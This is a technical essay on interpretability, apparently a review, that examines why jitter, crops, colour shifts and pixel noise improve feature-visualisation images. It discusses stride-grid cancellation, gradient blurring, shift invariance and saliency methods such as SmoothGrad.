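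The MACO rows show that random transformations do more than reduce high frequencies. The crops made a large difference there even though MACO fixes the strength of each wave, so they cannot have improved the images by removing high-frequency energy. They must have improved the phases, which determine whether the same energy forms edges and objects or a scatter of texture.

Conversely, a natural spectrum helped little without the transformations. Without crops or noise, MACO had a slightly worse FID than the Fourier basis but a slightly better plausibility distance. This fits Fort and Whitaker's remark that the transformations and the image representation depend on each other.

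The scores are rough. An FID above 200 is very poor by the standards of image generators. In the paper's main comparison, the full MACO method scored 230.7 on FID and 1,473 on plausibility distance on the same network, so the scores in the table can only be compared with one another.

The main comparison provides a useful control because it keeps the same ten transformations and switches from pixels to the Fourier basis. On three networks, the switch improved the plausibility distance by 3% to 5%. It improved the FID by 4% on one network and 8% on another, and made it 1% worse on the third. By these measures, with the transformations in place, the choice between pixels and the Fourier basis makes little difference.

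*Feature Accentuation* (2024), by contrast, found that ascent on pixels in InceptionV1, the network of the 2017 article, still tended towards adversarial noise, even though each step averaged over 16 random transformations, mainly crops. Ascent in the Fourier basis produced meaningful changes. The method starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen feature, while keeping the activations in an earlier layer close to the original ones. This starting point may explain the disagreement, because a photograph needs only a small change to excite a feature more strongly, and adversarial patterns can have a large effect with small changes. It is also possible that FID and plausibility distance miss fine texture that bothers a person.

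Transformations don't always remove the high frequencies. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all made with the Fourier basis on a vision transformer. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Images from LeNet and VGG, which are older and simpler networks, had no such excess. Fel and colleagues write that the 2017 recipe fails on modern architectures however many transformations one applies. They didn't compare the spectra with those of images made without transformations, so the result doesn't show how much noise the transformations removed.

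They also tested whether the images help people understand a network. Each of 174 participants saw pairs of copies of a photograph, with a different part hidden in each copy, and guessed which copy excited a class unit more. People who had seen MACO's images did better than people who had seen no images, but people who had seen images from the 2017 recipe, with ten transformations, did not do significantly better. So even a method with many transformations can produce images that do little to help people understand the network.

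### A transformation that leaves every pixel in place

*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) combines jitter with random colour changes. Its ColorShift transformation multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.4 and 2.7 and subtracts a random offset. Each step averages over up to 32 differently coloured copies of the image. The image starts as a small patch and grows in seven stages of 400 steps each, which helps keep the subject whole and near the centre.

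ColorShift was tested by generating images of a cash machine with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Without ColorShift, the images were noisy when the penalty was weak and blurry when it was strong. With ColorShift, the weight of the penalty hardly mattered, and the penalty could even be left out. Jitter seems to have been on throughout; if so, it was not enough by itself to remove the noise.

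This is hard to explain by movement of the image alone. Passing the gradient from a recoloured copy back to the original image only multiplies each channel by a factor, so no pixel moves across the sampling grid or mixes with another. ColorShift therefore cannot work by spreading a grid pattern over several positions or by the small blur that interpolation causes. Pixel noise also leaves every pixel in place, and it too seemed to help in the CLIP and MACO ablations. Some of the benefit must have another origin, perhaps the need for many versions of the image to score well at once.

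The cash-machine test has a weakness, though, because the network probably needed little regularisation. Ghiasi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial patterns, since such networks are easier to visualise. In their tests on this network, the random colours changed only when the image grew to a new size. An ensemble of one copy therefore kept the same colours for hundreds of steps, and it still gave satisfactory pictures.

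They also compared ColorShift with horizontal flips, random crops, milder colour changes and conversion to grey, on both the robust ResNet-50 and an ordinary one. ColorShift was the strongest. On the ordinary network, they also tested different combinations of ColorShift, growing the image and starting from the centre. They kept jitter in all of these comparisons.

The complete method worked with the same settings on dozens of networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLPs, which process image patches with fully connected layers. Ghiasi and colleagues made one image per class and measured how accurately other classifiers identified them. For images made from a vision transformer, average accuracy was 77.0%, against 35.2% for a version of DeepDream that relied on penalties for large pixel values and rough images. For an MLP, the complete method had no advantage, with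 49.2% against 51.3% for DeepDream. Both comparisons are between whole methods, and Ghiasi and colleagues mention that earlier methods of this kind already used jitter, so the large gain on the transformer probably came more from the other components than from jitter.

Noise is not always necessary. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* treats it as crucial, but *Feature Accentuation* reports good results without it. Heavy noise stopped that method from making any visible change, because the penalty for departing from the original activations dominated. *Feature Accentuation* may not need noise because its penalty and photographic starting point already keep the image fairly natural.

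### Crisper pictures with repeated parts

The earliest comparisons of images with and without jitter used AlexNet or its close relatives. Mahendran and Vedaldi show both versions of an image for the "tree frog" unit in the last layer, and the version with jitter has larger and crisper structures. Since their objective also penalises rough images, the pair presumably shows what jitter adds to a smoothing penalty, at least for one unit.

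Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got fairly good pictures from smoothing alone, and adding jitter made no qualitative difference. They ran 100 iterations of smoothing after every step of the ascent, which may have left little for jitter to improve. Jitter was more useful alongside a Gaussian blur that weakened during the run. The early blur helped the ascent find images with more overall structure, and jitter made them sharper.

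Nguyen and colleagues agree with Mahendran and Vedaldi that jitter tends to give crisp images. This is slightly surprising, because jitter is supposed to suppress high frequencies, and sharp edges need them. If jitter acts as a blur on the gradient, we still need to explain why the finished image doesn't look blurred.

Nguyen and colleagues report that images made with jitter still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments that did not form a whole, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They reduced the repetition by making a blurry object first, keeping the random windows near the centre, and sharpening the object afterwards. They improved the colours by starting from an average of 15 similar photographs. Both methods add information about what a photograph usually looks like, which random shifts evidently did not supply.

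Crops can make the repetition worse. In *Feature Accentuation*, small crops gave the picture more definition, but using only small crops scattered tiny hallucinated objects all over it. A mixture of sizes gave a better balance. A simple explanation is that when the objective averages the score over many small crops, an image scores well if each crop contains a small copy of the feature. A single large object would fill some crops with unhelpful fragments and leave others empty.

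### The price in activation

The images made with transformations activated their targets less. In Fel and colleagues' ablation, the logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7 when they removed crops and noise from MACO, and from 3.22 to 12.4 when they removed the transformations from the Fourier method. The transformations therefore lowered the logit by 57% in MACO and 74% in the Fourier method. If these values refer to the finished, untransformed images, they rule out, for this network, the explanation that random transformations just help the ascent find higher peaks of the original objective, because the less natural images had the higher logits.

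Jitter can lower activations too much for some purposes. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, used activation maximisation to find channels that respond to the same feature at different sizes. The analysis compares activations numerically, so each image had to strongly excite the neuron at the centre of its channel, and images made with high jitter did not do this reliably. Longon therefore used no jitter in two early blocks of the network, 4 pixels in parts of the middle, and the usual 16 pixels in the deeper layers. This raised the activations but made the images somewhat harder to interpret. Longon does not report how far high jitter had lowered the activations, so the choice is a practitioner's judgement, but it singles out jitter, since the rest of the 2017 recipe stayed the same.

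The difference between layers is probably due to the total stride, which in ResNet18 is 4 pixels in the first group of blocks and 32 in the last. A shift of 16 pixels therefore moves a pattern by four positions on the early feature maps, but by only half a position on the last ones. An early neuron at a fixed position responds to a small patch of the image, and the shift will often move the pattern out of that patch.

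*Feature Accentuation* needed gentler settings for single neurons too. It used crops as small as 5% of the image's size for class logits, but the minimum was 60% for a neuron at one position. A very small crop would usually leave out the part of the image that the neuron is supposed to respond to, or enlarge it beyond recognition.

Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more and larger transformations. Longon's settings follow a similar rule within a single network. Both rules would make sense if the useful amount of jitter grows with the spacing of the sampling grid. But deeper layers also respond to larger patterns, which can move further before a neuron stops responding to them, so the same rules could hold even if the grid had no effect.

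## Does jitter cancel the pattern left by the network's sampling grid?

Strides leave a repeating pattern in the gradient, aligned with the network's sampling grid. The grid stays fixed when the image moves, so shifting the image by a few pixels before each step makes the pattern fall on different image pixels each time. Over many steps, the uneven contributions should average out.

### What averaging over offsets removes

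With three equal weights and a stride of 2, the pixel gradients alternate 1, 2, 1, 2. Shifting the image one pixel to the right doesn't change the gradients at the network's input positions, but it moves each image pixel one position along, so the gradients mapped back to the image are 2, 1, 2, 1. The average of the two patterns is 1.5 at every pixel. In two dimensions, the gradients 4, 2, 2 and 1 average to 2.25 over the four possible offsets.

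Two such layers in a row give 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels. Averaging over offsets 0 and 1 then gives 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2, which removes the rapid alternation but leaves a coarser pattern. Averaging over all four offsets gives 2.25 everywhere. In general, a fixed pattern that repeats every s pixels in both directions disappears when the average covers all s × s offsets equally often, because each pixel then receives every value in the pattern the same number of times.

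The argument also works for a trained network with unequal weights. Shifting the image by the total stride s leaves a channel objective unchanged, apart from edge effects. Let F be the average of the objective over all s × s offsets. Any further whole-pixel shift only reorders these offsets, so F stays the same. A uniform grey image also stays the same under every shift, so the gradient of F at that image must be uniform. At other images the gradient can still contain high frequencies, but they must come from the image and the network's weights, because F does not depend on the grid's position. The argument applies less exactly to a neuron objective, because a shift also moves the image relative to the chosen unit.

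Jitter can cancel the grid pattern without any smoothing. If the gradient is a sharp edge multiplied by the grid pattern, its average over the random shifts is the same sharp edge multiplied by a constant. This may be part of why jitter tends to give crisp images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly attribute the crispness to jitter counterbalancing the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation. With the single-pixel filter of stride 2, for example, one offset fills in the even pixels and the other fills in the odd ones, so together they cover the image at full resolution. They give this explanation in a single sentence and do not test it separately.

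### DeepDream at one position and at many

The most direct evidence is a pair of pictures in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Olah ran DeepDream once with the network at a fixed position and once with a new position at each step. According to the captions, the artefacts are "severe" in the first picture and "reduced" in the second. Odena and colleagues credit Mike Tyka, one of the makers of DeepDream, with pointing out the connection to jitter.

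Only the position differs between the two runs, so this comparison is cleaner than most. But the article gives no measurement or jitter range, and moving the image may do more than change its alignment with the grid. A stricter control would shift the image only by multiples of the total stride. The image would then move about as much but keep the same alignment with the grid, so the chequerboard should return if cancellation removed it. Odena and colleagues do not report such a run.

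They claim only that jitter cancels some of the chequerboard, and suggest that DeepDream also benefits from optimising many features and several image sizes at once. Some of the pattern should remain because the ascent draws offsets at random. After n random offsets, a grid pattern typically keeps about 1/√n of its strength relative to the rest of the gradient. The DeepDream notebook takes ten steps at each image size by default, which leaves about 32%. The 2,560 steps of the 2017 recipe would leave 2% if the shifts covered the whole grid. Going through the offsets in order would take fewer steps, only four for a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

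A small number of steps may also explain why the pattern survived in one study. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that learn to move a robot arm towards a target. The networks had two convolutional layers and received camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Of the regularisers tried for activation maximisation, a combination of Gaussian blur, random scaling and random shifts worked best, but it still left high-frequency patterns, which Dai and colleagues attributed to strided convolutions.

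Dai and colleagues ran only 20 steps, so about 22% of a grid pattern would remain even with ideal shifts. The blur may have left more of it. In their pseudocode, each step shifts and blurs the image, then adds the new gradient. The blur therefore weakens the patterns from earlier steps, which might have cancelled the new one, and nothing blurs the final gradient. Their result is thus weak evidence against grid cancellation, especially as they mention it only in passing and do not compare images with and without jitter.

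### Fine patterns that survive every offset

Max pooling leaves a pattern that depends on the image as well as the grid, so jitter cannot fully average it out. For example, a row of four pixels, joined at its ends, might have the values 3, 1, 2 and 4, with pooling windows two pixels wide. At one offset, the windows contain 3 and 1, and 2 and 4, which gives a gradient of 1, 0, 0, 1. At the other, they contain 1 and 2, and 4 and 3, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1. The average is 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, because the brightest pixel receives a gradient at both offsets and the darkest at neither. Jitter can therefore slow the growth of an isolated speck without stopping it.

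Muzellec and colleagues found that max pooling with stride 1 adds less high-frequency content in VGG16 than max pooling with stride 2. Averaging stride-2 pooling over all its offsets uses exactly the same windows as stride-1 pooling, so jitter should bring a similar reduction, at least for a pooling layer that acts directly on the pixels. This evidence is indirect, because the equivalence is only approximate deeper in the network, and Muzellec and colleagues measured gradients at photographs rather than during an ascent with jitter.

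Patterns that the network has learned to detect can survive too. Suppose a filter with weights 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time, and ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. If the image alternates between 1 and −1, every output is 2 at one offset and 0 at the other, for an average of 1. The alternating image still scores higher than a uniform image, which scores 0 at both offsets, but jitter has halved its score. The opposite alternation has the same average, as expected if the grid's position no longer matters, and the starting noise determines which of the two grows.

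### How far the image needs to move

If jitter worked only by cancelling the grid pattern, shifts that cover one total stride would be enough, because wider shifts would only repeat offsets already in the average. Smaller shifts should remove fine patterns and leave coarse ones.

How much they leave is easy to calculate. A grid pattern is a sum of waves, and averaging over n consecutive offsets multiplies the strength of a wave with a period of P pixels by

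|sin(πn/P)| / (n sin(π/P))

which is zero when n is a multiple of P. The table shows how much of a wave with a period of 4, 16 or 32 pixels, three of AlexNet's total strides, would remain along one direction with the jitter ranges of several published methods. It assumes that every whole-pixel shift in the range is equally likely and that the run is long enough to sample them all well. For the 2017 recipe, it also assumes that both shifts run from zero upwards, and ignores the rotation and scaling between them.

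| Method | Shifts in pixels | 4-pixel wave left | 16-pixel wave left | 32-pixel wave left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, last layers | 0 to 7 | 0% | 64% | 90% |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | −5 to 5 | 9% | 39% | 82% |
| 2017 recipe | 0 to 16, then 0 to 8 | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| DeepDream notebook | −32 to 32 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fort and Whitaker | −56 to 56 | 1% | 1% | 9% |

DeepDream's jitter range contains 65 offsets, so it covers the positions within a total stride of 32 almost evenly, one of them three times and the rest twice. Nothing in the notebook indicates whether the range was chosen for this reason.

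Mahendran and Vedaldi used much smaller shifts. They set the number of offsets in each direction to about a quarter of the layer's total stride. For the last layers of AlexNet, this gives 8 offsets in each direction, or 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations. These shifts remove the 4-pixel and 8-pixel waves completely but leave most of the 32-pixel wave. Jitter still made their "tree frog" image crisper. Perhaps the patterns from the early layers cause most of the damage, which would fit their remark about early downsampling, or perhaps jitter helped in some other way.

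At AlexNet's first convolution, the total stride is 4, so their rule of using a quarter of the stride allows only one offset, zero. The layer therefore gets no jitter, even though its stride could already leave a 4-pixel pattern. For layers with a total stride of 8, the rule gives shifts of 0 or 1, which leave 71% of the amplitude of a 4-pixel wave. A rule based purely on cancelling the grid pattern would use the full stride.

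The widest shifts in the table are hard to justify by the grid alone. Fort and Whitaker's range contains 113 offsets, which is not close to a multiple of 32, so it cancels less of a 32-pixel wave than DeepDream's narrower range does. If shifts this wide improve the image, they must do so for another reason. A good test would widen the range step by step on one network and check whether the improvement levels off at one total stride. Mahendran and Vedaldi report no such test, and the prediction that it does appears to be untested.

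### Networks that blur before downsampling

A network that leaves no grid pattern should need less jitter. Suppose a filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel the filter centres on gets a gradient of 1/2. Each pixel in between gets 1/4 from each side, which also adds up to 1/2, so the gradient is uniform without jitter. In the forward pass, the same filter blurs the input slightly, which suppresses detail too fine for the coarser grid.

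In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed adding a blur of this kind before each downsampling step to make classifiers less sensitive to small shifts. According to *Frequency Pooling* (2021), Zhang's method makes the output more stable but does not fully remove aliasing. *Frequency Pooling* instead deletes every frequency that the coarser grid cannot represent. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) argues that earlier methods of both kinds still leave ripples, and softens the cut-off to avoid them. Ripples from a sharp cut-off would follow edges in the image rather than the grid, so jitter should not cancel them.

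Some results on image synthesis are consistent with expectation. For example, Odena and colleagues got milder artefacts from a scoring network without an early stride, and Hénaff and Simoncelli got cleaner image sequences by blurring before downsampling. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed photographs from DSIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor with cells 8 pixels wide. DSIFT divides each pixel's contribution smoothly between neighbouring cells, so the contributions add up evenly across the image. They used no jitter, and their average reconstruction error was 9.4%. But their penalty on rough images could have hidden a faint grid pattern, and the target activations already held a good deal of information about the photograph.

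In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared images generated from networks with different kinds of early processing. They made each image by starting from noise and adjusting it until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. Images from LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet with reduced aliasing, were easier to recognise than those from VOneAlexNet, another modified version.

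This fits the prediction, but the two networks differ in more than their aliasing. The experiment also did not test whether LowpassAlexNet benefits less from jitter. That would require comparing images from both networks with and without jitter, and such a comparison does not seem to exist. More importantly, Feather and colleagues found that images from the late layers of every network they tested were much harder to recognise than photographs, so reducing aliasing was evidently not enough to make those images look natural.

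### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer's gradient can repeat from patch to patch, so plain ascent might leave a texture that repeats every 16 or 32 pixels, depending on the patch size. Random shifts that range over a whole patch should remove it. The cancellation is less exact than in a convolutional network because a transformer also adds information about each patch's position, so moving the image by a whole patch can change the activations.

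Researchers use jitter on transformers, though not necessarily because of the patch grid. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi et al.) describes the usual rationale as the hypothesis that different views of the same image should get similar scores. That rationale applies equally to a network with no grid.

There is little evidence on whether the repeating texture appears without jitter. In *GradViT*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) recovered training images from a transformer's weight gradients by optimising random noise. They added a smoothness penalty on patches to help put the recovered content in the right place, which hints that patches can cause problems. But misplaced content is a different fault from a texture that repeats in every patch.

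Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualised features in a wide range of transformers, including ones with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches. They ran 400 steps, each using eight randomly altered copies of the image, with shifts of up to 32 pixels in every direction. This range covers a 16-pixel patch four times and a 32-pixel patch twice, plus one extra offset. They do not mention patch-sized artefacts, but shifts this wide should have removed nearly all of them. They report no images made without jitter, which would be more informative.

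Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave recognisable images for features in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. It failed for the keys, queries and values, the vectors that a transformer uses to exchange information between patches. High-frequency and adversarial patterns dominated those images, especially in deeper layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that a single number in these vectors may respond to many unrelated things, because the main network in the study has 3,072 feed-forward features per patch but only 768 numbers for each key, query or value. The patch grid was the same in both cases, and the jitter was wide enough to average over it, so the remaining noise probably came mostly from what the chosen features respond to rather than from the grid.

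## Does averaging over random changes blur the gradient?

Jitter cancels the grid pattern because that pattern stays at the same input positions when the image moves. If the rest of the gradient stayed in place too, the averaged gradient would be a blurred copy of the gradient without jitter, and fine noise would fade even in a network without strides.

### From shifts to a convolution

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues wanted to optimise a pattern over many shifted copies of an image without running the network on each one.

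Let Tₛ shift an image by s pixels, and let p(s) be the probability of that shift. The transpose of a shift is the opposite shift, so the averaged gradient is

∇F(x) = Σ p(s) T₋ₛ ∇f(Tₛx)

Dong and colleagues assume that a small shift of the image barely changes the gradient at each input position, so that ∇f(Tₛx) ≈ ∇f(x). Then

∇F(x) ≈ Σ p(s) T₋ₛ ∇f(x)

The right-hand side averages copies of a single gradient, shifted by different amounts. This is a convolution of the gradient with a kernel whose weights are the probabilities of the shifts. For example, if the gradient along a row is 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and the image shifts by −1, 0 or 1 equally often, the average is 0, 2, 2, 2, 0.

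To see what this does to each spatial frequency, take a wave that advances by w radians per pixel, and let every shift from −J to J be equally likely. Moving the wave by s pixels one way and s pixels the other way, and adding the two copies, gives the original wave multiplied by 2cos(sw). Adding up all the pairs and the unshifted copy, and dividing by the number of shifts, multiplies the wave by

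sin((2J+1)w/2) / ((2J+1) sin(w/2))

With J = 8, the average runs over 17 shifts. If the gradient alternates in sign from one pixel to the next, w is π. Nine of the shifted copies match the original and eight have the opposite sign, so the average has 1/17 of the original strength. A wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps about 0.60 of its strength. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical factors multiply, so a chequerboard falls to 1/289 of its strength.

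Apart from the notation, this is the formula for how much of a grid pattern survives jitter. There it applied only to the part of the gradient that belongs to the grid, but under the assumption of Dong and colleagues it applies to the whole gradient.

A uniform average is not a very clean blur, as the table shows. A negative number means that the bright and dark stripes have changed places. The last column adds a second, independent shift of −4 to 4 pixels. Ignoring the rotation and scaling between them, the two jitters in the 2017 recipe have the same effect on the strengths as these two shifts if they run from 0 to 16 and from 0 to 8.

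| Period of the wave in pixels | Left after shifts of −8 to 8 | Left after both shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 12 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Dong and colleagues compared kernels with equal weights, weights that fall linearly with the size of the shift, and Gaussian weights. They measured how often an adversarial pattern made for one classifier also fooled other classifiers that had defences. For the strongest of their three attacks, the success rate averaged over eight defences was 30% with equal weights, 40% with linear weights and 41% with Gaussian weights. In a separate test of Gaussian kernels, larger kernels produced smoother-looking patterns, and the success rate levelled off at a kernel size of about 15 by 15 pixels.

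These results provide little evidence about jitter, because the method applies the kernel directly to one gradient, and a blurred gradient naturally gives a smoother pattern. Blurring the gradient directly is also a form of preconditioning, since it leaves the objective unchanged. The results are relevant to jitter only if real shifts act like the kernel, which depends on the assumption.

### A shift-invariant objective escapes the blur

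Dong and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that convolutional networks are nearly shift-invariant. They reason that if a network responds in almost the same way to an image and a slightly shifted copy, its gradients at the two should be almost the same too.

Averaging over random shifts does not blur the gradient of an exactly shift-invariant function. If f(Tₛx) = f(x) for every shift, the averaged objective F is the same function as f, so it has the same gradient and jitter has no effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) proves that when a function is invariant to a shift, or to any other transformation that an orthogonal matrix can represent, its gradient transforms in the same way as the image. Reversing the transformation on each copy's gradient therefore gives the same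 result for every copy, so averaging does not blur it.

If a gradient both moves with the image and stays in place, moving it must leave it unchanged, so it must have the same value at every pixel. Exact invariance therefore contradicts the assumption for any gradient that varies between pixels.

Two small functions show the extremes. The first is half the sum of the squared pixel values, a miniature DeepDream objective. Its gradient is the image itself, so the image 0, 0, 5, 0 has the gradient 0, 0, 5, 0. Shifting the image one pixel to the right, with wrap-around, changes the gradient to 0, 0, 0, 5, and shifting that gradient back gives 0, 0, 5, 0 again. The same is true of every shift, so averaging over any set of shifts leaves the gradient unchanged.

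The second is a linear template at a fixed position, f(x) = w · x. Its gradient is w for every image, so the assumption holds exactly. If w is (0, 6, 0, 0) and the shifts are −1, 0 and 1, the averaged gradient is (2, 2, 2, 0), so jitter does blur this template.

A unit deep in a network is probably somewhere in between: it looks at a fixed region of the image but tolerates small movements inside it. A simple model of such a unit is

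f(x) = ½ Σ mᵢxᵢ²

where m is a fixed window, large near the unit's position and zero far away. The gradient at pixel i is mᵢxᵢ. Jitter replaces each mᵢ with its average over the shifts and leaves xᵢ alone. The edge of the window becomes softer, but a sharp edge in the image stays sharp in the gradient.

Jitter should therefore blur the gradient strongly for neuron objectives, particularly in early layers, where units behave most like templates. It should blur the gradient only weakly for channel objectives, which are closer to shift-invariant. A class score should behave more like a channel objective if the network averages over positions before its final layer. These predictions are derived from simplified functions, and nobody seems to have tested them by comparing the gradients of a neuron and its channel in the same network, with and without jitter.

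One hint that averaging blurs the gradient is Longon's decision to drop jitter for neurons in early blocks of ResNet18. An early unit that detects stripes with a period of 4 pixels is a good candidate for a template, and averaging over 17 equally likely shifts would leave only 1/17 of the template's amplitude. Saying that jitter blurs this template is equivalent to saying that it moves the pattern away from the neuron.

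The "tree frog" image of Mahendran and Vedaldi is at the other extreme. They used 8 offsets in each direction, which would have turned every sharp edge in the gradient into a ramp about 8 pixels wide if the whole gradient had stayed in place. Instead, the image became crisper. This is only one picture, and limits on pixel values can turn a ramp back into an edge late in a run, but it is hard to see how a strong blur would improve the edges.

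### How gradients move in real networks

Real networks are not exactly shift-invariant, so neither extreme is enough to predict their behaviour. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), by Azulay and Weiss, gives the example of InceptionResNetV2, which has a total stride of 60 and so should be exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600.

The departures can be large. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that moving an image by one pixel can change a classifier's output with 30% probability. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), in which Richard Zhang proposed blurring before downsampling, describes outputs that oscillate as the image moves.

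Dong and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They shifted 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels in each direction, gave them to four classifiers, and averaged the loss over the images at each shift. The resulting loss surfaces were generally smooth. However, an average over 1,000 images can be smooth even if the loss for each image jumps, because the jumps happen at different shifts. Dong and colleagues also measured only the loss, but their assumption is about the gradient.

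The experiments of Crabbé and van der Schaar come closest to measuring the gradient. They transformed an image, for example by shifting it, computed saliency maps before and after, and used cosine similarity to test whether the map had moved with the image. A score of 1 means the map moved exactly as the image did.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested convolutional networks on small pictures of clothing. When the network ended by averaging over all positions, which made it invariant to shifts, the gradient moved with the image, as the proof requires. They then replaced the averaging with a layer that treats each position separately and trained the network on randomly shifted pictures. Its predictions were still almost invariant, but the scores of the saliency methods fell significantly. They found a similar pattern for rotations and reflections of colour photographs, where the network's predictions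 stayed almost invariant during training while its gradient stopped moving with the image.

So f can change very little under a shift while its gradient changes a lot. This weakens the invariance objection for real networks, which are only nearly invariant. But it doesn't show that averaging convolves the gradient. A low score means only that the gradient didn't move with the image, and it may have either stayed in place or changed into something else.

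If the gradient changes erratically from one shift to the next, the erratic parts also partly cancel, and averaging over n independent shifts reduces them to about 1/√n of their strength. This cancellation involves no kernel and shrinks coarse erratic patterns as much as fine ones. But if most of the erratic part is fine noise, the averaged gradient will look smoother, as if blurred. A smooth averaged gradient is therefore poor evidence for the convolution.

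To separate these effects, one could compare the gradient at a shifted image with both the original gradient and a copy of it moved by the same shift. Measuring both similarities separately for coarse and fine detail would show how much of each the jitter blurs. No one seems to have made these measurements, which would be best done on half-finished images from an ascent, since their gradients may behave differently from those of photographs.

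Networks with exact shift-invariance offer a simpler test. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, describe a design that handles aliasing in both the downsampling and the activation functions, so the output stays the same even when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* instead describes a design that selects the sampling grid separately for each image, for example the one that has the most energy. Jitter with wrap-around should not change a class score in either network. If it still improved the pictures, that would count against grid cancellation, blurring and any other explanation that relies on averaging over shifts.

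### Noise added to the pixels

Many recipes also add random noise ε to each pixel. Papers often call this smoothing too, but it smooths f itself. The averaged objective becomes E[f(x + ε)], the average value of f over images close to x. Two images are close if their pixel values are similar, regardless of which pixels are neighbours.

The linear template's gradient is w at every image, so the averaged gradient is still exactly w with any amount of noise, even if w alternates from pixel to pixel, whereas jitter with J = 8 would reduce that alternation to 1/17 of its original size. In general, zero-mean noise changes the averaged gradient only if the gradient depends nonlinearly on the image.

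Max pooling is nonlinear, and noise changes its gradient considerably. In the earlier example, a window with the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.49 passed the whole gradient to the first value. If each value receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first is the largest about 28% of the time and each of the others about 24%. Averaged over the noise, the window passes almost the same gradient to all four values, as average pooling would. This may be one reason why noise helps in convolutional networks.

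The best-known use of the idea is *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which cleans up saliency maps. It adds noise to copies of a photograph, computes the gradient of the class score for each copy and averages the results. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivative of the score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They gradually changed a photograph, by so little that the start and end looked identical, and tracked the derivative for a single pixel. It varied strongly, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. If these fluctuations mean little, a local average is a better guide to the function than the gradient at one point.

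They present this as a conjecture and mention that noise might instead affect different textures differently. They judged the maps by eye and saw the most improvement for objects on a uniform background, which they could not explain. According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, however, Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

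The word "smooth" may cause some of the confusion. The exact average is always the gradient of a smoothed function, but the resulting map need not look smooth across the image, as the alternating template shows. Averaging only 50 copies also leaves about 14% of any independent fluctuation.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a method for making saliency maps for vision transformers, fits this distinction because it uses shifts and noise as separate steps. It averages over small rotations, random flips and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height, mapping each result back to the original position. The paper proves that this averaging fully preserves any part of the map that moves with the image and cannot strengthen the rest. In the paper's example images, the averaging suppresses the patch-grid artefacts, and adding pixel noise then removes more of the fine, unstable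 detail.

SmoothGrad, which uses noise alone, left visible patch-grid artefacts in the paper's comparisons. The paper also tested whether the maps point to the right object in a 2 by 2 grid of photographs, where a map with no information would score about 25%. On four transformers, SmoothGrad scored 30% to 34% and the plain gradient multiplied by the image scored 30% to 33%, so noise alone evidently did not fix the problem.

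The full method scored between 51% and 66%, but not all of that is due to shifts, because Wróbel and colleagues also discard part of the gradient before averaging. They hold the attention weights and similar quantities constant during backpropagation, because how these quantities change with the image can dominate the gradient and make it unstable. The result shows that shifts and noise remove different faults, but it doesn't show how much either would help activation maximisation, which follows the full gradient.

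### High frequencies in brightness and in space

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes differentiation as a high-pass filter, which strengthens fast variation, and random perturbation as a low-pass filter, which weakens it. Together they form a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies.

The frequencies here describe how quickly the network's output varies as a pixel's brightness changes, not how quickly brightness varies across the image. Suppose that, as one pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, the output follows a wave of height 1 and period 1 plus a ripple of height 0.01 and period 0.01. The ripple is a hundred times smaller but varies a hundred times faster, so both have the same maximum slope. The ripple can therefore affect the gradient as much as the wave does, even though it can raise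 the output only a hundredth as much.

Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a wave of period P by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). At σ = 0.01, the ripple almost vanishes, while the broad wave keeps 99.8% of its amplitude. At σ = 0.1, the broad wave still keeps 82%. Gradient ascent with noise would therefore follow the broad wave, almost unaffected by the ripple. This is an attractive explanation of how noise could help, because averaging would remove misleading slopes without blurring anything across the image.

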